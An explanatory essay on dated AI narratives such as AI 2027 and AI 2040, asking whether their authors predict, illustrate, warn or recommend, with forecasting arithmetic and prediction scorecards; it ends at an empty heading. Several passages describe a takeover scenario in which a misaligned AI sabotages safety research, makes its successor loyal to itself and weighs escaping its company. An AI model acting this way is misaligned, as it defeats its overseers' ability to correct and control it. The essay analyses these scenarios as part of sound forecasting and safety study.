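# Stated purposes of dated AI narratives: prediction, illustration or argument

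## Dated AI narratives and what their authors say they are for

A dated AI narrative is a story of how artificial intelligence will or could develop, with events dated by month or year. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. On its front page, the authors call the story their "best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI and write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They add that it is not a recommendation, and say they hope to start a broad conversation about where the world is heading and "how to steer toward positive futures".

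Forecasting and starting a conversation about how to steer AI are different purposes. A forecast can be accurate even if nobody acts on it, but a conversation about steering matters only if it changes what people do, which is part of what the forecast covers. Since 2021, other writers have also used dated narratives and given other reasons for doing so, such as exploring a neglected possibility or setting out what governments ought to do.

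Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project after leaving the company in 2024, and the group released *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The story centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are impressive but unreliable in 2025. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research, and by early 2026 they make its algorithms improve 50% faster than they otherwise would. A successor triples the pace in January 2027. China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of the leading American model and stays close behind, and the race pushes both countries to cut corners on safety. During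 2027 the AIs pass the level of AGI, artificial general intelligence, which matches people across cognitive work. Superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at all of it, follows by early 2028. The story has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), a post that accompanied the release, Alexander writes that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could move against humans as early as 2030, once the economy can run without them. If its makers do align it, he writes, power goes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

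### Four purposes

A prediction, or forecast, is a claim about what will happen that can be checked against events. Kokotajlo's earlier blog post, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), is an example. He wrote a future history of each year from 2022 to 2026 and tried to make it as realistic as he could.

An illustration is a story told to show how a future could fit together and what assumptions it needs, without claiming that this future is the likeliest. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) comes close to this. The author, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, describes where current trends might lead if they continue, and makes the account "deliberately extremely specific" rather than abstract. But the author also promises "concrete guesses" in the same introduction, which brings the story close to prediction, and commenters treated its claims as guesses. One objected that AI progress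 seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that intelligence keeps rising in the story, but by then hardly anything is held back by a lack of it. This reply defended the story's internal logic, and the exchange then turned into a dispute about how fast a robot economy would really grow.

CitriniResearch published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an investment memo, in February 2026. It is written as if looking back from June 2028, after AI's success had wrecked the economy. In the opening paragraph, the firm calls the memo a scenario and says its "sole intent" is to model a possibility others had neglected. But in the same paragraph the firm also hopes that readers will come away better prepared for "left tail risks", investors' term for unlikely but very bad outcomes.

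That hope is close to the third purpose, warning, which means telling a story of a bad future so that people act to prevent it. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) and the half of *AI 2027* in which the race goes on both have the subject matter of a warning. But subject matter doesn't establish purpose, since an author can describe a catastrophe simply because it looks like the probable outcome.

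A recommendation is a story of a future that its authors think people should aim for. The AI Futures Project adopted this purpose for its second large scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. The announcement describes what the group thinks should happen rather than what will. It still makes two predictive claims: that superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030, and that the plan is "plausible enough to aim for". A recommendation needs both claims, because a plan is worth adopting only if it is needed and could work.

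Warning and recommendation are both forms of advocacy, meant to move readers toward a belief or policy the author already favours. Each purpose has its own test of failure. Events that go another way refute a prediction but not a warning, since people may have heeded it. An illustration fails if its steps do not follow from one another, even if its dates turn out to be right, and a recommendation fails if the plan would not work or would do harm. So a wrong date in one of these stories is a fault only if the author was predicting.

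| Narrative | Date | Form | Purpose, in the author's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | Future history by year, 2022 to 2026 | "as realistic (to me) as I can currently manage" |
| Joshua Clymer, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Early 2025 | Story of an AI takeover within two years | The title commits only to "might happen" |
| *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | February 2025 | Future history in three parts | "how the future might go if current trends in AI continue" |
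| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Story by month and year, with two endings | "Our goal is predictive accuracy" |
| CitriniResearch's memo | February 2026 | Fictional memo dated June 2028 | "a scenario, not a prediction" |
| AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* | 2026 | Story of a plan to delay superintelligence | "a recommendation, not a prediction" |

The same organisation said in 2025 that it was not making a recommendation and in 2026 that it was not making a prediction, which suggests that it regards the two as separate activities and expects readers to confuse them. Its statements about the first scenario give more purposes than the label suggests. *AI 2027* says on its front page that the exercise made the authors notice questions and connections they had missed, which is a benefit of illustration. It also says that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right, which is a benefit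 of prediction. Alexander said at the launch that the team also hoped to make its timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least to get people to say specifically why they disagreed. Any forecaster wants to be believed, so this aim does not show that the accuracy claim was insincere, but a text can have this effect on readers whether or not its forecast is right.

### The older division of scenarios

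Futures studies, the academic field concerned with methods for thinking about the future, had sorted scenarios in a similar way long before. In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Börjeson and colleagues based their typology on three questions a user may want answered: what will happen, what can happen, and how someone can reach a specific target. They called the corresponding types predictive, explorative (or exploratory) and normative. The reference page *Scenario methods* describes two subtypes of each. Predictive scenarios are either forecasts, which follow the expected course of events, or what-if scenarios, which work out what would follow from a specified event. Explorative scenarios deal with either outside forces the user cannot control or the results of strategies the user might choose. Normative scenarios reach their target either by adjusting the present system while preserving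 it or by transforming it.

Prediction and recommendation fit this scheme easily. AI Futures Project's second scenario is a transforming normative scenario, because its target can't be reached while the AI race continues. *AI 2027* is a forecast until its endings divide, then is closer to a pair of what-if scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues allow a single study to mix types in this way. Illustration is mostly explorative, though a story that projects current trends forward could equally count as a what-if scenario.

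The typology has no separate category for warnings. A warning starts from an outcome to avoid rather than a target to reach, as normative scenarios do, so its story may be predictive or explorative even though its aim is practical. The category is missing because the typology classifies scenarios by what the user needs to know, not by what the author wants the user to do. Its "users" even include people who never asked for the scenario addressed to them. A government official can therefore read an author's forecast as a what-if exercise, and may benefit more from reading it that way.

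*Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is purely explorative. The team chose nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations. The conditions include whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement restricting AI development. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into roughly ten clusters. The published set, in CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

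The team left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely downloadable and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more to policymakers. It said outright that such futures were not unlikely. This exclusion shows how far the scenarios are from a forecast, and it means that the share of them that go badly can't be read as a probability.

The word "scenario" once had a narrower meaning. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener helped to popularise the word in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, quote their definition as a "hypothetical sequence of events leading to a possible future". All six narratives in the table meet this definition, which requires only a possible future. But Börjeson and colleagues, who use the word more broadly because practitioners do, note that Kahn and Wiener would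 have refused to apply it to predictive work. Kokotajlo's team follows the later usage when it calls one text both a scenario and a best guess, and a reader who knows the older usage may see a disclaimer that the team did not intend.

In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Kahn argued that someone who describes a future world and gets it wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommended a policy. He wanted anyone recommending a policy to go back over the material and ask how it might be wrong. By that standard, a plan needs more checking than a forecast, unless the forecast also recommends something in effect.

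Kahn and Wiener did compare futures by likelihood, though they described it in terms of surprise. In their own article in the *Daedalus* issue, they extended current trends into a "surprise-free" projection, one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. Kokotajlo applied much the same test in 2021, when he said he knew of no equally detailed trajectory that was clearly more plausible. A future can pass this test and still be improbable, because it is compared with each alternative separately rather than with all of them combined.

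### The likeliest year and the middle year

The same thing happens with a single date. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives these made-up chances for the year in which AGI first arrives:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 22% | 32% |
| 2028 | 16% | 48% |
| 2029 | 12% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 15% | 85% |
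| Later or never | 15% | |

The modal year is the single most likely one, here 2027. The median year is 2029, when the cumulative probability that AGI has arrived first passes 50%. The median is later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it. An average can't be calculated because "never" has no year. This forecaster could honestly set a story in 2027 as the most likely year while giving a 68% chance that AGI will arrive later.

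Alexander reported at the launch that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*. They kept the story's date because 2027 was still his modal year and because changing it "would be annoying". Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures the team considered possible would unfold more slowly. On 22 November 2025, the team added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was the modal year at publication and that the medians were somewhat later.

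In *AI 2027*, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027. While the story's start date is a mode, the team describes this pace as roughly its median guess, with a range of up to about five times faster or slower.

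## Prediction: the story as a best guess

Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the whole of *AI 2027* their best guess, though they did not expect all of it to happen. The story contains many claims, from a fictional company's revenue to the motives of its AIs. Interviewed by Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims. He regards such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting, in which people put a probability on a specific event by a specific date, such as a 30% chance that AGI arrives by 2028.

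In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at its level of detail. On the largest questions, such as when AI would automate human work, whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. Then they filled in details they knew were unlikely, because a story has to be specific. For example, the AIs in the story come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, such as knowledge and influence. This was the likeliest candidate on the team's list, but Lifland recalled giving it a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

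A best guess of this kind is a fairly strong claim about the outline of events and a weak one about most of the details. Readers can't always tell which parts are the strong claims. According to expandable notes in *AI 2027*, the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, but the narration uses the same matter-of-fact tone for events the authors thought likely and events they had more or less picked from a list.

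### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo set out the method in *What 2026 looks like*. The writer describes the first year, treats that description as if it had really happened, writes the second year on that basis, and so on. Forecasters call this conditioning. In Kokotajlo's 2023, for example, investors pour money into apps built on language models, and most of the apps don't work. In his 2024, some of the apps begin to work, but the hype fades because people had expected much more. The 2024 chapter is a guess about what would follow from his 2023, so he would have had no reason to stand by it if the real 2023 had gone differently.

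He chose this order because he thinks most authors work backwards, starting with the ending and arranging events to reach it. This is a serious fault in a forecast because some chain of events leads to almost any ending. An author who starts from an AI takeover will find a route to one, whether or not a takeover is likely. Working forwards means accepting whatever ending the guesses lead to.

Guesses made by working forwards can still be poor. Kokotajlo wrote that he had to make up a lot, and that constantly asking what would really happen made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". In many places he kept steps he found implausible because he couldn't think of anything better.

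The *AI 2027* team used the same method on a larger scale. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as a game, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and that they first arrived at the race ending, in which the AIs take over.

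The authors wrote the slowdown ending differently. They started from the same branching point and asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control. This is still a kind of prediction, a guess about how events would unfold if they went well, but the authors chose the outcome in advance. Their claim to have written forwards applies only to the race ending and the events that both endings share.

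Scrapping a draft and starting again lets an author repair early periods that were written before it was clear what they would lead to. But the author now knows where the first draft ended, so writing the periods in order gives weaker protection against steering the story towards a conclusion. The result also still depends on the author's judgements, and the method doesn't protect those from the author's existing beliefs. Someone who already thinks that AI companies will cut corners on safety will judge, at each step, that they most likely cut corners.

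### The 2021 standard and the challenge to critics

Kokotajlo's 2021 standard was that he knew of no equally detailed path "clearly more plausible to me". The comparison has to be limited to equally detailed paths because a vague story is always at least as probable as a detailed version of itself. Without that limit, the least detailed forecast would count as the best. For example, "AI agents become useful by 2026" is true in every world where "AI agents trained on the board game Diplomacy become useful by 2026" is true, and in many others.

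The words "to me" make the standard depend on what one author knew, so outsiders can't check whether he met it. But he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and he invited anyone who later held this against his judgement to produce a story of their own, written in 2021, that was about as detailed and more accurate. If they could, he wrote, "I bow deeply in respect!"

This is a fair answer to a critic who only lists Kokotajlo's mistakes, since anybody who commits to that much detail will make some, but it is a weaker answer to one who thinks he should have been less confident. Hardly anyone in 2021 was writing year-by-year accounts of AI's future, so a story could win this contest and still be a poor guide. Kokotajlo's terms would also exclude a careful forecaster who gave probabilities for ten separate events instead of writing a story, although those probabilities might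 have been more useful.

The challenge works better when critics write their alternatives before the events. The *AI 2027* team promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Lunt thought the team's predictions were "way off", and wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* after realising that he could not claim to have been right unless he registered his own predictions publicly. His post opens with a remark by Scott Alexander, who had hoped that the scenario would be detailed enough for people to call it totally wrong "and write their own thing".

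### The arithmetic of detail

Suppose a story contains twenty details, and each has a 90% chance of coming true, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty come true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 80% each, it is about 1%. If the details instead depend on one another, but each has a 90% chance given that all the earlier ones have come true, the chance is still about 12%, because the probability that all of them come true is the product of these conditional probabilities.

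The same author should expect eighteen of the twenty details to come true. If the details are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least sixteen will. So the author can be nearly sure that the story is mostly right while giving an 88% chance that at least one detail is wrong. One wrong detail is almost no evidence against the author, but five or six would count as evidence.

The details in a real story depend on one another. If the Chinese government never decides to make AI a priority, for example, the story's accounts of the theft, the arms race and the panic in Washington could all be wrong. A detailed story is therefore more likely to be very accurate or very inaccurate than it would be if its details were independent.

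A different problem arises with rare events. Lifland gave the example of some "super crazy thing" with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so an author who writes down the likeliest event each month will never include it. Over 24 months, though, it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once:

| What happens in 24 months | Chance |
|---|---|
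| No upheaval in any month | 48% |
| One upheaval, in one particular month, and none in the others | 1.5% |
| At least one upheaval, in whichever month | 52% |

If five unrelated kinds of upheaval each have a 3% chance of happening in any month, the chance of two years without any is under 3%, and the average number of upheavals over that time is between three and four. In any single month, though, the most likely outcome is that none happens. An author who follows the most likely path month by month would therefore write two calm years, despite being about 97% sure that at least one upheaval would happen.

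The same thing happens with a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss, but nobody should expect to see it. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and 40 tails, though each such sequence is less likely than 100 heads. A best guess can therefore be either the most likely sequence or a typical one, and the two can look very different.

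Taken literally, Kokotajlo's 2021 standard favours the most likely sequence of events. In the table, the calm story is about thirty times as probable as any story with one upheaval in a named month, so it meets the standard better than any of those equally detailed stories. But a reader who prepared for two calm years would more likely than not face an upheaval.

Lifland told AXRP that the team saw this difficulty and had not worked out in much detail what it was optimising for. They tried to be as detailed as they could while keeping the story plausible, and also to stop it from becoming too normal. He thinks they probably didn't go far enough, and suggested they might have "sampled more crazy things". Sampling here means letting chance decide what happens each month, so that the story contains about as many upheavals as the team expects, although the particular upheavals are arbitrary.

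He also mentioned that each strange event gives critics something to attack, because that exact event is very unlikely. He did not say that this had kept events out of the story, but the prospect of such criticism pushes anyone who publishes a best guess towards a story that is easier to defend line by line and less typical of what they expect.

### Which came first, the story or the numbers

The team published research supplements with *AI 2027* on computing power, security, the AIs' goals, timelines (when AI reaches the first major milestones) and takeoff (how fast it then advances to superintelligence). According to Lifland, they did the calculations for some of the supplements first and then turned the results into a story.

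Romeo Dean did much of the work on the compute forecast early, and the team carried its numbers more or less directly into the scenario. The numbers were also easy to adjust later, since a somewhat bigger data center rarely changes the plot. The supplement on goals started as a list of hypotheses, because the team did not know what the AIs would want. The team then put the most likely one into the story.

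The team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when new dates or a new pace would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so they made few changes to the story. The takeoff forecast did help them space the milestones. For each stage, they estimated how long it would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortened the estimate to allow for help from AI. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, an AI that outdoes humans at all AI research tasks in August, and superintelligence in December. Otherwise, Lifland said, the two supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning.

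The starting date came from Kokotajlo's own median at the beginning of the project. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought then that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train them for those. The date therefore rested on an argument, possibly a good one, rather than on the output of a model.

What a criticism of a supplement can show depends on when the work was done. The authors took numbers from the compute forecast, so an error in it would undermine those numbers. They made the timelines model, which the blogger titotal attacked at length in 2025, after they had settled on a date. An error in that model therefore undermines the published case for the date without showing that the original guess was wrong. The model also supports the date less than it seems to, because a later calculation with inputs that the authors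 chose is weaker evidence than an independent one would be.

According to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, two versions of the timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the possibility that the model was mistaken or left out important factors. A reader in April 2025 could therefore find three different dates for this milestone, one in the story, one from the model and one from Lifland.

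### Probabilities, claims that can fail and revisions

An author who calls a story a prediction has obligations that a novelist doesn't. They should say how likely the main events are, make claims specific enough to be proved wrong, and publish any changes to their views. The two stories meet these obligations to different degrees.

*What 2026 looks like* contains almost no probabilities. Kokotajlo later said that his median forecast for AGI was about 2029 when he wrote it, but the story stops in 2026. Some claims are precise. He predicted that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5×10^25 arithmetic operations and that the biggest models of 2023 would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Others, like "The hype is building", are hard to prove wrong. He conceded to Collier that his claims about new chip factories were not quantified enough to judge how wrong they were.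 He revised a few passages after readers corrected him. The promised continuation past 2026 never appeared; Alexander explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI limited what he could say in public.

*AI 2027* does much better at making specific claims. A panel beside the text tracks quantities month by month. For 2026, it lists $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain and 38 gigawatts of peak power for the world's AI data centers. The supplements contain probability distributions for the main milestones. Its weakness was in how it presented its forecasts. When newspapers reported in the winter of 2025–26 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for catastrophe, several compared the old modal year with a new median, which exaggerated the change. AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong but "tricky", because the team had not reported its old medians very prominently.

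The same post gives a history of both forecasters' medians for AGI, including these:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Few forecasters publish a record as full as this one. It shows that in 2021, the forecasts of two people who later wrote a single best guess together were 31 years apart. In the nine months after publication, both moved their forecasts later.

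The forecasts then began moving earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All six authors now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive during 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

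Frequent revision makes a forecaster more useful to readers but harder to grade, because anyone who updates every few months will have a good forecast by the time the event arrives. Judging *AI 2027* as a prediction therefore means judging the April 2025 version, with the medians its authors held then.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead admitted that they had never been clear whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplements implied the first, but some of the forecasters had been assuming the second. They decided to base their dates from then on on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They consider this more informative, and it does separate a technical question from a political one. It also means that a missed date will not count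 against their forecasts if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down.

### Scoring the stories

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer went through Kokotajlo's chapters for 2022 to 2024 and graded everything that he could reasonably state as a prediction. He found 35 claims:

| Spicer's grade | 2022 chapter | 2023 chapter | 2024 chapter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
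| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Claims graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Spicer was justifiably impressed. Kokotajlo was writing more than a year before ChatGPT, and none of the wrong claims was an easy prediction, since Spicer rated them all as at least speculative. The best predictions included the estimate for the largest training run of 2024, and the worst included the claim that the chip shortage would ease as new factories opened. The predictions were less accurate for later years, as one would expect when each year builds on guesses about the one before.

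The count is less reliable than it looks. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He gave "the hype is building" the same weight as a figure for computing power, and when he had an AI model search the text, it found two predictions he had missed. Kokotajlo's own verdicts have also varied, as with his prediction that the internet would split into ideological territories, one of them built by a Christian coalition. In a comment on Spicer's post, he pointed to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and joked that maybe things were "basically on track". A year later he told Collier that the prediction had failed.

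Without stated probabilities, the grades also can't show whether Kokotajlo was suitably confident. He got 54% of the claims fully right. If he had privately given each one about a 54% chance, he judged his own knowledge very well, but if he had given each 90%, he was badly overconfident.

The AI Futures Project graded its own story, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). The report gives each measurable quantity a multiplier, where 1 means that reality is keeping pace with the story and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real software problems, the team had expected the best score to reach 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. The team averaged the results by category because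 seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all fifteen would have given 0.75. By August, with newer data and some of the older predictions removed, the team put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's.

The multiplier is then used to correct the forecast. The story's takeoff runs through 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending about 33 months after. Dividing both figures by 0.65 shifts it to late 2027 through mid-2029. This correction keeps the story useful after its dates have slipped, but it assumes that events will follow the same course at a different speed. The team asks whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely" but does not say how large a departure would count. In the scenario, China begins merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026. The August update counts this as a miss because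 the authors had seen no sign of it. An event that has not happened on time may happen later or never, and the multiplier cannot be used to determine which.

The plot of 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is the most important quantity in the story and among the hardest to measure. In February the team found that the real speed-up was behind the story's, largely because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. In August it was still well behind the other measures. In November, based on METR's estimate, it was five months ahead of the story. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so a good part of that change could come from uncertainty in the estimates.

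A good score so far is better evidence for some parts of the forecast than for others. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. From 2027 they had to guess how those trends would change once AI was doing the research. By the autumn of that year in the story, they were guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than themselves, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record from 2021 should increase people's trust in the later scenario. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. He explained that the newer story covers fewer years but more technological change.

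A forecast's accuracy depends on the kind of claim as well as the date. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts in both stories have largely held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly haven't. Spicer had the same impression of the 2021 story. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine how AI goes, and that nobody can extrapolate from trends whether the US and China will negotiate or race. *AI 2027* branches at such a decision, when a committee of officials and company executives votes on whether to slow down.

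## Illustration: writing a story to find hidden assumptions

A story about a decision like that one can be useful even if nobody can predict the vote, because the writer has to work out what each choice would lead to. Somebody can believe that AI will take over the world without ever having decided which AI does it, what it wants, what computers it runs on, who notices, or how long it all takes. Someone writing a dated story has to decide these things, because what happens in April has to follow from what happened in March. Often an answer comes easily, but if every answer the writer can think of looks implausible, the writer has found an assumption that the abstract claim depended on. *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project post announcing *AI 2027*, says the whole point of the scenario is to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia.

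In one common picture of a takeover, a misaligned AI escapes from its company and spreads across the internet. Kokotajlo's team had to decide what such an AI would run on. Lifland explained in the AXRP interview that the leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. The more machines it took over, the more likely someone would be to notice. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AI, Agent-4, therefore stays at OpenBrain, where it sabotages some of the safety research and tries to make its successor loyal to itself.

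Kokotajlo had favoured this idea for some time, so the team didn't discover it by writing the story. But putting it in a plot let other people question the assumptions behind it. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why Agent-4 manages to align its successor when humans had failed to align Agent-4. Lifland answered that far more thinking goes into the second attempt, perhaps a thousand times as much, and conceded that an AI unable to align its successor might do better to escape. Filan also pointed out that staying put looks best if one company is well ahead, because an AI that captures that company is close to capturing the government.

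The same procedure works on policy proposals, according to AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Many people say that America should beat China to AGI. The post considers what would happen next, a question it takes from the essayist Gwern. If America got there a year early, it could spend the year hacking Chinese AI projects, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. An author has to choose among these to write the next twelve months of the story, even though people can argue for winning the race without choosing.

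### The 2021 workshops

Kokotajlo's first stated reason for writing *What 2026 looks like* was that a writer can learn from a concrete example that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed. He thought that serious discussion of the future was mostly about abstract topics, such as economic growth rates and whether one AI project or several would lead, and that people neglected stories as an addition to it. Some stories of AI catastrophe by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proved helpful to people, but they had no dates or durations and hardly any numbers, and Kokotajlo wanted more detail.

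He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who had asked for a trajectory giving the world's GDP in every year until an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he did not know how to write an "internally consistent, plausible trajectory" himself, except for a "ridiculously fast takeoff".

That exception probably exists because slow takeoffs are harder to write about. If AI goes from ordinary to superhuman almost overnight, governments, markets and voters have no time to react, so the author can leave their reactions out. In a slow takeoff, the author has to describe years of reactions. But a future that is hard to write about isn't necessarily unlikely. Lifland's median for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is two years, and he gives roughly a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more. He also told AXRP that slow takeoffs are in some cases harder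 to analyse, as well as less pressing. If writers avoid slow takeoffs because they are harder, collections of these stories will contain too many fast ones.

Kokotajlo wrote his story for an online workshop on 25 and 26 June 2021, which he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In his announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), he asked participants to write short future histories, or vignettes, criticise the implausible parts of each other's stories, then revise and repeat. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants didn't need literary talent or even realistic views about the future. The stated result was that they would understand their own views better, and they could choose whether to add their finished stories to a collection.

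AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists five aims, none of which is to predict what will happen. The group wanted to check that abstract views, including both proposals for a safe future and stories of extinction, have plausible concrete versions. It also hoped to develop better intuitions, notice recurring themes, reduce bias by filling out the range of possible futures, and keep a collection for others to use. By October, it had run two small workshops.

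The project revised each story until criticisms of its realism subsided. This is sensible, but criticism can also subside because the critics share the author's assumptions. The project also had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, so its collection could show that a certain kind of future is coherent, but not how common that kind is.

A tabletop exercise deals with part of this problem, because different people represent the different sides. AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players. It begins in April 2027 of the group's scenario, the last point that the team felt was anything like a robust prediction. The player in charge of China looks for what China would gain, so an author who has forgotten China's incentives soon finds out. Repeated runs also produce a range of outcomes that a single written story can't convey. Most end with superintelligence,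 but they differ in whether the AI follows human intentions and whether Taiwan is invaded, and a few have ended in a third world war.

### The slowdown that nobody could write

Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a slowdown ending for *AI 2027* in which a pause of two or three months was too short to solve alignment but things still turned out well. They couldn't make it realistic because of the geopolitics needed to give the researchers more time.

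By that point in *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain. A long American pause would give China the lead unless the US government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. Company executives in the story consider both options extreme and unlikely. In the published ending, OpenBrain slows down only a little and switches to a safer way of building AI. It has a few months' lead and no time to test the new AI properly, but the AI turns out to be aligned. Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in this ending, and Lifland agreed.

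The attempt exposed an assumption that Lifland considered worth knowing about. Someone who hopes to solve alignment by slowing down late in a close race must assume either that a few months will be enough or that the rivals will stop too.

It is weaker evidence about the world than it may sound, though, because the team may have overlooked something. They had also fixed the starting point after the weights were stolen and a dangerous AI was at work, and many possible solutions would have had to begin earlier.

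The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, suggests that the starting point mattered a great deal. According to *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking the other side's compliance, much of which didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". This also changed what they thought policymakers should work on now. The revised story still depends on governments paying for the programme and keeping to the deal.

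To decide whether such a step is plausible, the group asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. A story in which a country signs a pause and never looks for a way to cheat fails this test. One commenter on the post objected that the test doesn't work for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export policies the commenter thought came from ego or whim. The group allows irrational behaviour if the story gives a reason for it. The objection is still fair, because a writer can call a step implausible only by relying on some theory of how people behave, and a wrong theory will make plausible steps look implausible.

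### Naming what the AI wants

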